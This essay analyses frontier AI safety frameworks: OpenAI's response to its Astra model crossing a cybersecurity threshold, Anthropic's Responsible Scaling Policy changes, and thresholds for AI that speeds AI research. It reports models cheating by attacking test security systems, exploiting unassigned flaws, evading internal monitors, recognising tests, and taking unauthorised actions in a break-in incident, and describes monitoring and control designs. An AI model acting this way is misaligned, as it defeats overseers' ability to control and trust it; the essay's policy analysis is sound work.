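OpenAI used automated tests and human experts to rate Astra. One of the automated tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, warns that Astra may have seen some of these flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

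OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 percent on this version, more than three times the 11.5 percent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's fall from 100 to 39 percent suggests that memory contributed to its perfect score on the original test, although the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted in the test.

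The expert-led tests came closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's security specialists asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the specialists found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to defeat the public version. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

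OpenAI also hired an outside security company, Irregular, which gave both models 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that an attacker using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on systems with all their defences in place. In one example, Astra attacked a browser whose sandbox the testers had disabled.

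The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts described two, and Irregular found none that met its stricter description. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's framework lets it weigh all the evidence together. Still, this looks more like a cautious judgement than a clear crossing of the threshold. Astra would almost certainly have fallen short under the first route in the 2023 version, which required attacks on all software.

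OpenAI deserves credit for that caution. It declared the higher level even though it could have argued that Astra was still only High, and despite the incentive Anthropic had described not to declare a threshold crossed. The decision may have been easier because the company was already under scrutiny for the break-in and had begun much of the necessary security work.

OpenAI also went from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating in 25 days, while Anthropic was still unsure about biology after nine months. Much of the difference probably comes from the subject, since testers can safely let a model attack real software in a laboratory and see whether it succeeds.

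### The safeguards and their cost

OpenAI wanted to prevent malicious people from using Astra to attack others, and to prevent Astra itself from doing things nobody had authorised, as the models in the Hugging Face incident had done.

For internal work, OpenAI strengthened the sandboxes in which models run code and cut the riskiest work off from the internet. It encrypted saved copies of Astra. New versions had to pass tests of their behaviour before staff could use them as coding agents, and only a limited group could use them at first.

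The largest change was to monitoring. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. Under the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

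This rule is a small default pause, better specified than the one in the framework. It has a time limit, names the teams responsible, and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It is also much easier to follow, because it stops one task rather than a company's main product.

For the public version, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other systems scan conversations for dangerous material and can block an answer. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors the public model for unauthorised actions.

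Vetted security professionals can apply for fuller access. OpenAI found that Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack, while the version for approved defenders completed 92 percent. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then expand access.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for them. The safeguards sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios noted that the restrictions would also prevent some businesses and agencies from using Astra to fix their own security weaknesses.

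These drawbacks are still modest next to those of an open-ended pause. OpenAI had been improving its cybersecurity safeguards with each model since it released its first High model in February. It therefore already had many of the necessary parts, and good reason to expect that a search for stronger safeguards would succeed. By the reasoning of the earlier worked example, it should have built the better sandboxes and wider monitoring before the summer instead of waiting for an alarm. OpenAI had even warned in its 2025 framework that a High model able to work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitors.

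The safeguards also have gaps. The public monitor runs at the same time as the model, so Astra can do something harmful before the monitor stops it, and one interface for outside programmers has no such monitoring. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

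OpenAI argued that better behaviour partly made up for this. In one test, it gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. It also noted that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

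### What OpenAI halted

Taken literally, "halt further development" would have required OpenAI to stop all training of Astra until it had settled on a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only one type of training, for two weeks, then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. It kept testing Astra and preparing it for release. The large run that it held until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the delay mainly affected those.

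There are reasonable arguments for this narrower approach. A complete halt would have prevented OpenAI from building some safeguards, since teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests requires further training. OpenAI also needed to run the model to find out how dangerous it was and whether the new controls worked. A sensible version of the rule would have exempted such work. OpenAI did prioritize safety research when it moved projects into its more secure environments.

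The framework is also inconsistent. Its list of thresholds includes an instruction to halt development, but elsewhere OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues. OpenAI's conduct fits the second rule much better, since on 7 August it was already describing the new controls as a way for "further development of this model" to happen safely.

OpenAI could also argue that the halt did not yet apply on 7 August, because it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. The framework calls for work on safeguards to begin when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and OpenAI did this. But OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in the same post that announced the safeguards were sufficient, so a duty to halt that began only with confirmation would have ended immediately. Any developer could avoid a halt in the same way by leaving a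 model at "cannot rule out" until its safeguards were ready. A default pause therefore needs to begin with the first serious doubt to have much effect.

### Whether the default pause worked

This episode can be seen as a success. OpenAI had no finished response to a Critical model, but it did have a rule that made it hard to carry on as usual. It slowed down, built stronger safeguards in less than a month, and then released the model. Fortune described the pause in roughly this way, as a commitment under OpenAI's framework that gave the company time to work out protections.

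OpenAI was responding to two events at once, so it is hard to tell which event led to which measure. The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September and the system card give some idea.

| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident in one post, both events in another |
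| Holding the largest training run | Both events, and the need for stronger evidence of safe behaviour |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Alarm about Astra |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | Alarm about Astra |
| Restricting advanced cybersecurity features | Astra's abilities |

The two-week pause attracted the most attention, but it is the hardest response to attribute to the threshold. On 18 August OpenAI presented it as a response to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September it said it had paused "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its training systems more secure. According to Fortune, OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". These statements can all be true, but they leave the threshold's role unclear. Dalton's remarks at the security conference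 show that OpenAI was already slowing its research before it announced the alarm.

If OpenAI had had no Critical threshold that summer, it would probably still have responded to the break-in by stopping the risky research runs and rebuilding its sandboxes. It might well have paused some training too. The threshold seems to have mattered more for Astra itself, because it gave OpenAI a reason to apply the strictest controls to a model that had done nothing wrong, extend monitoring to all its use of tools, and delay the release. The warning had a smaller effect than the success story implies, but it had a real one even though nobody had prepared a complete response.

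Without the break-in, OpenAI would have had the same warning but less public pressure and less security work under way. A single episode is not enough to tell whether OpenAI would have slowed down anyway.

### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

A less flattering but accurate description of the procedure is that OpenAI wrote the standard after the alarm, when its model was nearly finished, and then decided for itself that it had met the standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The reader who criticised the framework in 2025 advised people to assume that OpenAI would do "whatever leadership wants".

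The standard consisted mostly of goals. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to attack hardened systems, and had to quickly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model. These goals are more specific than anything in the 2025 framework because they name the harms to prevent, but they set no limit on how often a safeguard may fail. Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate is much better than Sol's 59 percent, but Astra is also the more dangerous model, so the improvement does not show that 91.5 percent is good enough.

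OpenAI may have had a clearer standard in private. Its framework calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a minimum level of effectiveness for it. The system card summarises an internal report on Astra's safeguards and leaves out details that might help attackers. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of those details secret, but publishing a minimum refusal rate would help attackers little and would let outsiders see whether OpenAI had lowered its standard to fit the model.

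Four private companies tried to get around the system's safeguards, with more information about how they worked than an ordinary user would have. None found a method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get the model to help with attacks, and OpenAI put fixes in place. These tests are better evidence than a company's assurances, but OpenAI chose the criteria, and none of the testers could have stopped the release.

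Writing the standard late had one advantage. By August, OpenAI had seen its models break into a real company and could design a test based on what had happened. A list of safeguards from April 2025 might have concentrated on malicious users and missed some practical weaknesses in OpenAI's own research systems. It may therefore be best to write a standard before the alarm and revise it once the danger is better understood. Outsiders could then compare the two versions and ask OpenAI to explain any change.

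Both accounts can be right because they answer different questions. The slowdown gave OpenAI time to build safeguards that it did not have in July. To judge whether those safeguards were sufficient, the public has only the test results and OpenAI's assurances.

### The missing standard and the biological threshold

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when the warning came. On 18 August it promised a revision, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was already working on one. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating two weeks later, it was still using the 2025 definition. It had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but that document explains how the company meets its legal duties and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The safeguards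 for Astra set a precedent for the next Critical cybersecurity model, but they are not a general Critical standard that would cover models dangerous in other ways.

Biology is the obvious area where OpenAI may need a planned response. The system card rates Astra as High for biological and chemical abilities, and OpenAI used four tests to check whether it might be Critical. Each measures a skill that could contribute to designing a dangerous pathogen, such as predicting how a change to a protein will affect its function. Astra scored below the warning level on all four.

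| Test | Astra's best result | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus used in gene therapy | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI describes these warning levels as preliminary. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of them, and admits that choosing a level is difficult. The tests also provide only indirect evidence. Astra came closest to the warning level on the first test, where it did no better than Sol.

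OpenAI writes that it is "beginning to prepare" for a model that crosses the biological threshold. It is developing four scenarios of how someone might misuse such a model. At a two-day OpenAI workshop, 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped the company decide which abilities to test and expanded its list of possible safeguards. OpenAI has not yet said which of those safeguards it would require or how well they would have to work.

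Some of what OpenAI built for Astra would carry over to a biological model. It could monitor the model in much the same way, and it already has an access programme for approved biology researchers. But a software company can often fix a flaw once someone reports it, whereas OpenAI wrote in 2025 that society has few safeguards available against a new pathogen. Releasing a biological model with imperfect protections and improving them later is therefore riskier. OpenAI may not have long to decide what it would require. In cybersecurity, only about six months passed between the release of its first High model and the alarm about Astra.

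## Anthropic's safety levels and the safeguards left undefined

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to avoid the position OpenAI was in when Astra triggered its warning. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic would leave the highest levels undefined at first and define each one before its models reached it.

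| Level | Models at this level | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obviously harmless, such as a chess program | None |
| 2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| 3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to copy themselves and act alone | Security against criminals and terrorists; expert testing that finds no route to catastrophic misuse |
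| 4 and above | Left for later | Left for later |

Each level had two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures, mostly security against theft, had to be in place before Anthropic trained a model at that level, and deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used it. Anthropic described both in some detail for level 3. World-class experts would spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic would release it only if they failed. Software would scan conversations, including those of Anthropic's own staff, for attempted misuse.

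Anthropic deliberately left the level 4 safeguards undefined. The highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, but nobody had built a level 4 model. Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected that any safeguards it wrote so early would soon look wrong.

To make it safe to leave some levels undefined, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. If a model came close to an undefined level, the company would stop training until it had defined that level and put the containment measures in place. OpenAI later adopted a similar default pause. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

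Anthropic wrote in one place that it would define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, but its more specific promise covered only the dangerous abilities and the tests for them. The level 4 safeguards had no deadline of their own, so Anthropic could have met the specific promise on time and still not have known what to do if a test found those abilities.

Anthropic did offer a guess at what Level 4 would require. Security would have to make stealing the model prohibitively costly, even for a state with help from many Anthropic employees and the model itself. Anthropic would also need good evidence that the model would not try to undermine its safeguards, and outside auditors would check the company's work. From the start, Anthropic thought the security alone would probably require new research and several years of planning.

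### The level 3 alarm

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. But the model did better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic switched on the protections because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed them.

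Anthropic could do this because the work was already well under way. In October 2024, seven months earlier, it had published a description of its planned level 3 safeguards. After releasing Opus 4's predecessor under level 2, it decided to use the level 3 safeguards on its next top model whether or not the tests required them. Deciding early gave its staff time to find problems.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check each request and each answer as it appears and block dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations, and at first they covered only biological weapons. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, phrasings that reliably get past a model's safeguards, because making a weapon takes many steps over a long period and an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working.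 Anthropic added slower checks on past conversations, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and exemptions for organisations it had vetted.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One required a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, this limit would make stealing them slow and give security staff a better chance of noticing.

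Anthropic did not publish a total cost. It reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had expected in its policy. The classifiers needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Karnofsky, who advised on the work, has said that it required help from many departments with other priorities and that he is unsure the work was worth all the effort. But he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something like the policy.

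Because these safeguards cost fairly little, Anthropic could justify them without knowing whether the alarm was right. In the earlier worked example, safeguards that prevent the harm and cost 5 units are worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 5 percent, while a long pause that costs 50 units is worthwhile only above 50 percent.

Anthropic wrote its safeguards down in advance but still changed them. In the month it released Opus 4, it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give many people an unprotected model. This is plausible, but the timing was awkward, and a post published as news of Opus 4 came out was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Because the standard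 was written down, outsiders could at least see what Anthropic had changed.

### Why the higher levels stayed blank

By the time Anthropic activated level 3, it had dropped its promise to write tests for level 4. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that version 2.1 removed this promise in March 2025 because dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups. The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources develop weapons. Anthropic was thus still adding conditions that would require stronger safeguards, but according to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the level 4 standards.

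In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained why it was abandoning the original design. In 2023, the company had expected that it might be unable to provide the highest safeguards alone, but had hoped that by the time they were needed, everyone would see the danger and governments would help. Filling in the undefined safeguards therefore depended on political support as well as better technical knowledge.

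The support was supposed to come from the alarms. If a model crossed an important threshold, Anthropic would show its evidence to governments and other companies and urge them to act. But the evidence on biology stayed in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone and Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic took precautions with its own models but had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

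Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If a trial shows that an old model is dangerous, its successors probably are too, but a finding that the old model is safe is only weak evidence that the new ones are.

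Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had described a similar problem a year earlier in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). He said that for almost every kind of threat, it was becoming harder to argue that models lacked dangerous abilities. He thought developers would soon have to rely on evidence that their safeguards worked.

Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success. But it found that American federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that crossing a threshold did not by itself produce political action.

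The last obstacle was security. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the protection of model weights on five levels. The fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers, and Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that this is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's own level 4 corresponded to RAND's fourth level, so the quotation does not quite fit it. But RAND's fourth level still requires keeping out state-backed thieves, and Painter said that people disagree about whether a company can do this at all, or for how long. Someone told him that, for a small developer, meeting even less demanding requirements might mean taking an entire team of 30 off its research.

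Anthropic could have escaped the problem by defining level 4 in a way that was easy to meet. The company says it rejected this idea because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund consider two other ways Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper. It could have paused and fallen behind its rivals, or used an exception in the policy that applied when competitors were less careful. They worry that the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They conclude that dropping the promise openly was the best available choice.

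### What replaced the pause promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the two side by side. Besides a threshold for AI that automates research, it covers these dangers:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
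|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as level 3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons that could be far worse than COVID-19 | Extend level 3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
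| Sabotage by AI systems that people trust with important work | Publish the systems' abilities, how Anthropic monitors them and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |

The change is clearest in the second row. A model that could help experts create an unprecedented weapon would be much more dangerous than Opus 4, but all Anthropic promises to do on its own is broaden its existing protections. The stronger response is now a recommendation. It sets a standard of proof instead of listing safeguards, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models. The company admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a strong argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge.

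Anthropic tries to keep pressure on itself by publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its goals include researching unusual ways to protect model weights and keeping central records of all important AI development, which AI systems can search for signs of trouble. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it.

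The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the dangers. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This would at least record that the company was continuing despite a danger it recognised.

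Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that passes the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms. Anthropic was already running trial reviews in February, though it was not yet required to.

Version 3.0 still includes promises to delay, but they depend on Anthropic's position relative to competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a model that passes the AI research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is under control or no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It also promises a serious effort to copy any better safeguard a rival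 has if the safeguard would cost Anthropic no more than it costs the rival, but it does not commit to delaying in that case.

Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether these conditions apply. Rivals do not usually reveal what their unreleased models can do. The promises are therefore weakest in a close race between companies that distrust one another, which is when a promise to wait would be most useful.

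### What changed later in 2026

After readers asked about pausing, Anthropic added in April that it "would strongly consider" a pause even in situations the competitor rules do not cover. It described this as a clarification. The addition leaves Anthropic free to pause but includes no conditions that would lead it to.

Other changes affected oversight. Later in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic began requiring public notice of every deletion from a report. But it stopped promising to show the complete text to all employees with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see it, while the others get a version with minimal deletions. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share throughout a growing company.

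Anthropic also revised the thresholds. Since May, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons has been whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, someone with skills that perhaps only hundreds of people have. This describes the danger more clearly than "significantly help", although testers would still have trouble measuring it. Anthropic rewrote its AI research threshold twice. None of the four updates between April and July restored the old promise to pause.

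In April Anthropic announced that it had launched the security research projects promised in its roadmap and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. This is only weak evidence that the new approach works, because starting a project is much easier than securing a model against a foreign intelligence agency.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke important promises and made it harder for people to trust AI companies in future. He thinks the company should accept the consequences, although he doesn't think it should have kept a bad promise just because it had made one, and he thanks it for announcing the change before it had to pause.

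Anthropic's own statements support much of this charge. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part. The summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

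Employees sometimes went further in conversation. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the text was clear, and that he never said Anthropic could not change it.

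Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revisions and exceptions, but the 2023 exception was narrow. It covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic added in a footnote that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Version 2.0 broadened the exception in October 2024, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

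Mowshowitz thinks version 3.0 goes much further because it lets Anthropic cross a dangerous threshold first. It does allow this in a close race, but Anthropic has promised to wait if it has clear evidence that nobody else is near the AI research threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not "actually help anyone" if competitors kept going, and denied that the company had made a U-turn. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how willing governments and rivals would be to cooperate. Their colleague Drake Thomas prefers the new policy, but writes that many employees, including himself, had made the early commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

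The critics seem right about what Anthropic led people to believe. Its defenders are right that it changed the rule before declaring that any model had reached the undefined levels, so it did not secretly train or release a model that its own policy prohibited. Habryka himself thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for breaking a promise.

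Critics also fault what Anthropic did while it waited for governments to act. A reader Mowshowitz quotes argues that if competition was forcing the company to give up valuable protections, its leaders should have said so loudly and campaigned for an international pause. Williams and Freund similarly find that Anthropic supports regulation less than its own argument implies it should. The company's leaders could not fully control how slowly governments responded, but they had some influence.

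Painter also worried that, without a threshold that stops development, the risk could rise gradually and never set off an alarm, he told *TIME*. Regular Risk Reports may help, but a long document that appears every few months is easier to overlook than a company that has stopped training its models.

### What a definition could have changed

Anthropic kept the safeguards it had defined and withdrew the promise that depended on undefined ones. This suggests that leaving safeguards undefined made the promise easier to drop. Nobody had built systems to meet level 4, and critics could not point to a list of protections that the company had removed. But level 3 was also much cheaper to meet than level 4, and Anthropic might have kept it for that reason alone; one company's experience is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

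The difficulty of achieving security against states was probably the deciding factor. Writing down a standard does not make it easier to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. Even with a detailed definition, Anthropic would have faced the same choice between a long pause and a broken promise, and an equally strong temptation to break the promise, which economists call time inconsistency.

However, Anthropic's 2023 sketch went beyond security. It also included outside audits, automatic monitoring of all use of the model, including by staff, and alarms that would shut the model down. A company can begin any of these without a government's help. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools within weeks. In 2024, Anthropic could have made the measures it could take alone firm requirements and marked the others as needing outside help. Version 3.0 makes a similar division,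 but it came after the pause promise had already become a problem, and it turns many of the measures Anthropic could take alone into goals.

If Anthropic had defined the safeguards earlier, it might also have learned sooner that it could not provide them alone. It had guessed in 2023 that level 4 security would take years to plan. Working out then who would have to do what, and at what cost, might have revealed the problem by 2024. According to the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, governments were more willing to consider strict regulation at the time companies were promoting voluntary commitments. Thomas disputes that the commitments weakened the case for regulation, and says Anthropic hoped they would become a model for it. Either way, a public statement that no single company could provide the next level of safeguards would have helped legislators while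 they were still deciding what to require.

The best argument for leaving safeguards undefined is that early definitions are often wrong. Anthropic replaced its detailed level 3 requirements with broader goals in 2024 because it wanted more flexibility, and Karnofsky warns that a badly chosen target can draw staff away from more useful safety work. A first draft of level 4 would probably have needed corrections too. But Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, and could have corrected it during those revisions.

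## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

The gap between warning and response is widest for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for this capability, but none has published a full set of safeguards that would make it safe to continue after a model crosses one.

The fear is that a model that designs better models would cause harm indirectly, by making progress too fast for people to supervise. OpenAI warns that new abilities and risks could appear too fast for its current oversight to catch them, and that people could lose control of the AI itself. Anthropic expects that faster AI research could bring forward every other danger in its policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly treats the ability as making all AI risks harder for society to manage.

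The safeguards for biology and cybersecurity don't fit this danger well. A developer loses little by training a model to refuse to help with a weapon. Here the dangerous use is research inside the company, which is also the use the company wants most. Protecting the model's weights stops thieves from using it to speed up their research but doesn't limit the company's own. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it said that the danger from a model able to do junior researchers' work was mainly sabotage from within and generally did not depend on theft.

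Faster research also leaves less time to look for a remedy. Suppose a new safeguard takes six months to build. If AI progress is five times as fast as in 2024, models advance in that time as much as they would have in 30 months at the 2024 pace. If AI also speeds up work on the safeguard fivefold, it takes about five weeks, and models advance only as much as they would have in six months at the 2024 pace. So it matters a lot whether safety work speeds up as much as the rest of AI research. Writing monitoring software might, but negotiating with a government or building a secure data centre probably would not.

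### Three companies' definitions

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI defines as meeting either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The "lagging indicator" is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

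Anthropic has one threshold, also with two routes. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Doubling researchers' productivity does not count, because it does not necessarily double progress.

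In July 2026 Anthropic said that it would not consider the threshold crossed by the second route if AI were doing a great deal of the research but other sources of progress were drying up, so that the overall pace stayed the same. Its reason was that the pace might well stay level in future. This is sensible if the worry is runaway acceleration, but oversight also depends on people understanding the research, and they could lose track of it even at a constant pace. Anthropic's other route would cover this only once models could replace the entire research staff.

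A model reaches Google DeepMind's lower level if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and if progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially". A model reaches the higher level if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

| Threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
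| OpenAI, Critical | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic | Security research, central records of AI development, tests of the model's goals and behaviour, and published Risk Reports; delay only in some competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Stronger security; a safety case before public release or high-risk internal use |
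| Google DeepMind, automation | Exceptional security, which the whole industry would have to adopt; the same safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### How much progress fits into "several months"

OpenAI's lagging indicator fires only after the acceleration has lasted for a while. If research runs at $k$ times the 2024 pace for $T$ months, the progress made in that time is

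$$P = kT$$

months of 2024-style progress. OpenAI sets $k$ at 5 but does not say how long "several months" is. It does give four weeks as an example of how long a generation would take at the faster pace.

| Months at five times the 2024 pace | Equivalent at the 2024 pace | Complete model generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | 3 |
| 6 | 30 months | 6 |
| 7 | 35 months | 7 |

All of this happens before the warning comes. The table also leaves out the progress made while the pace is rising. If the pace climbed steadily over a year from the 2024 level to five times that level, it would average three times the 2024 level. That year would bring 36 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, all before the period the table covers.

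Anthropic's policy includes an example in which developers each year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. If that was the pace in 2024, three months at five times that pace would equal about a 16-fold increase, and seven months about a 600-fold one.

Such a demanding indicator makes some sense when the response is as drastic as a halt, because false alarms should then be rare. Several months of fivefold acceleration would be hard to dismiss as chance. But an alarm that is nearly always right can still come too late. The leading indicator is supposed to provide the earlier warning, and OpenAI has not published a test for it.

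Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is much lower. Six months at that pace would produce 12 months of ordinary progress, compared with 30 months under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but that has not yet happened.

### The case for an earlier trigger

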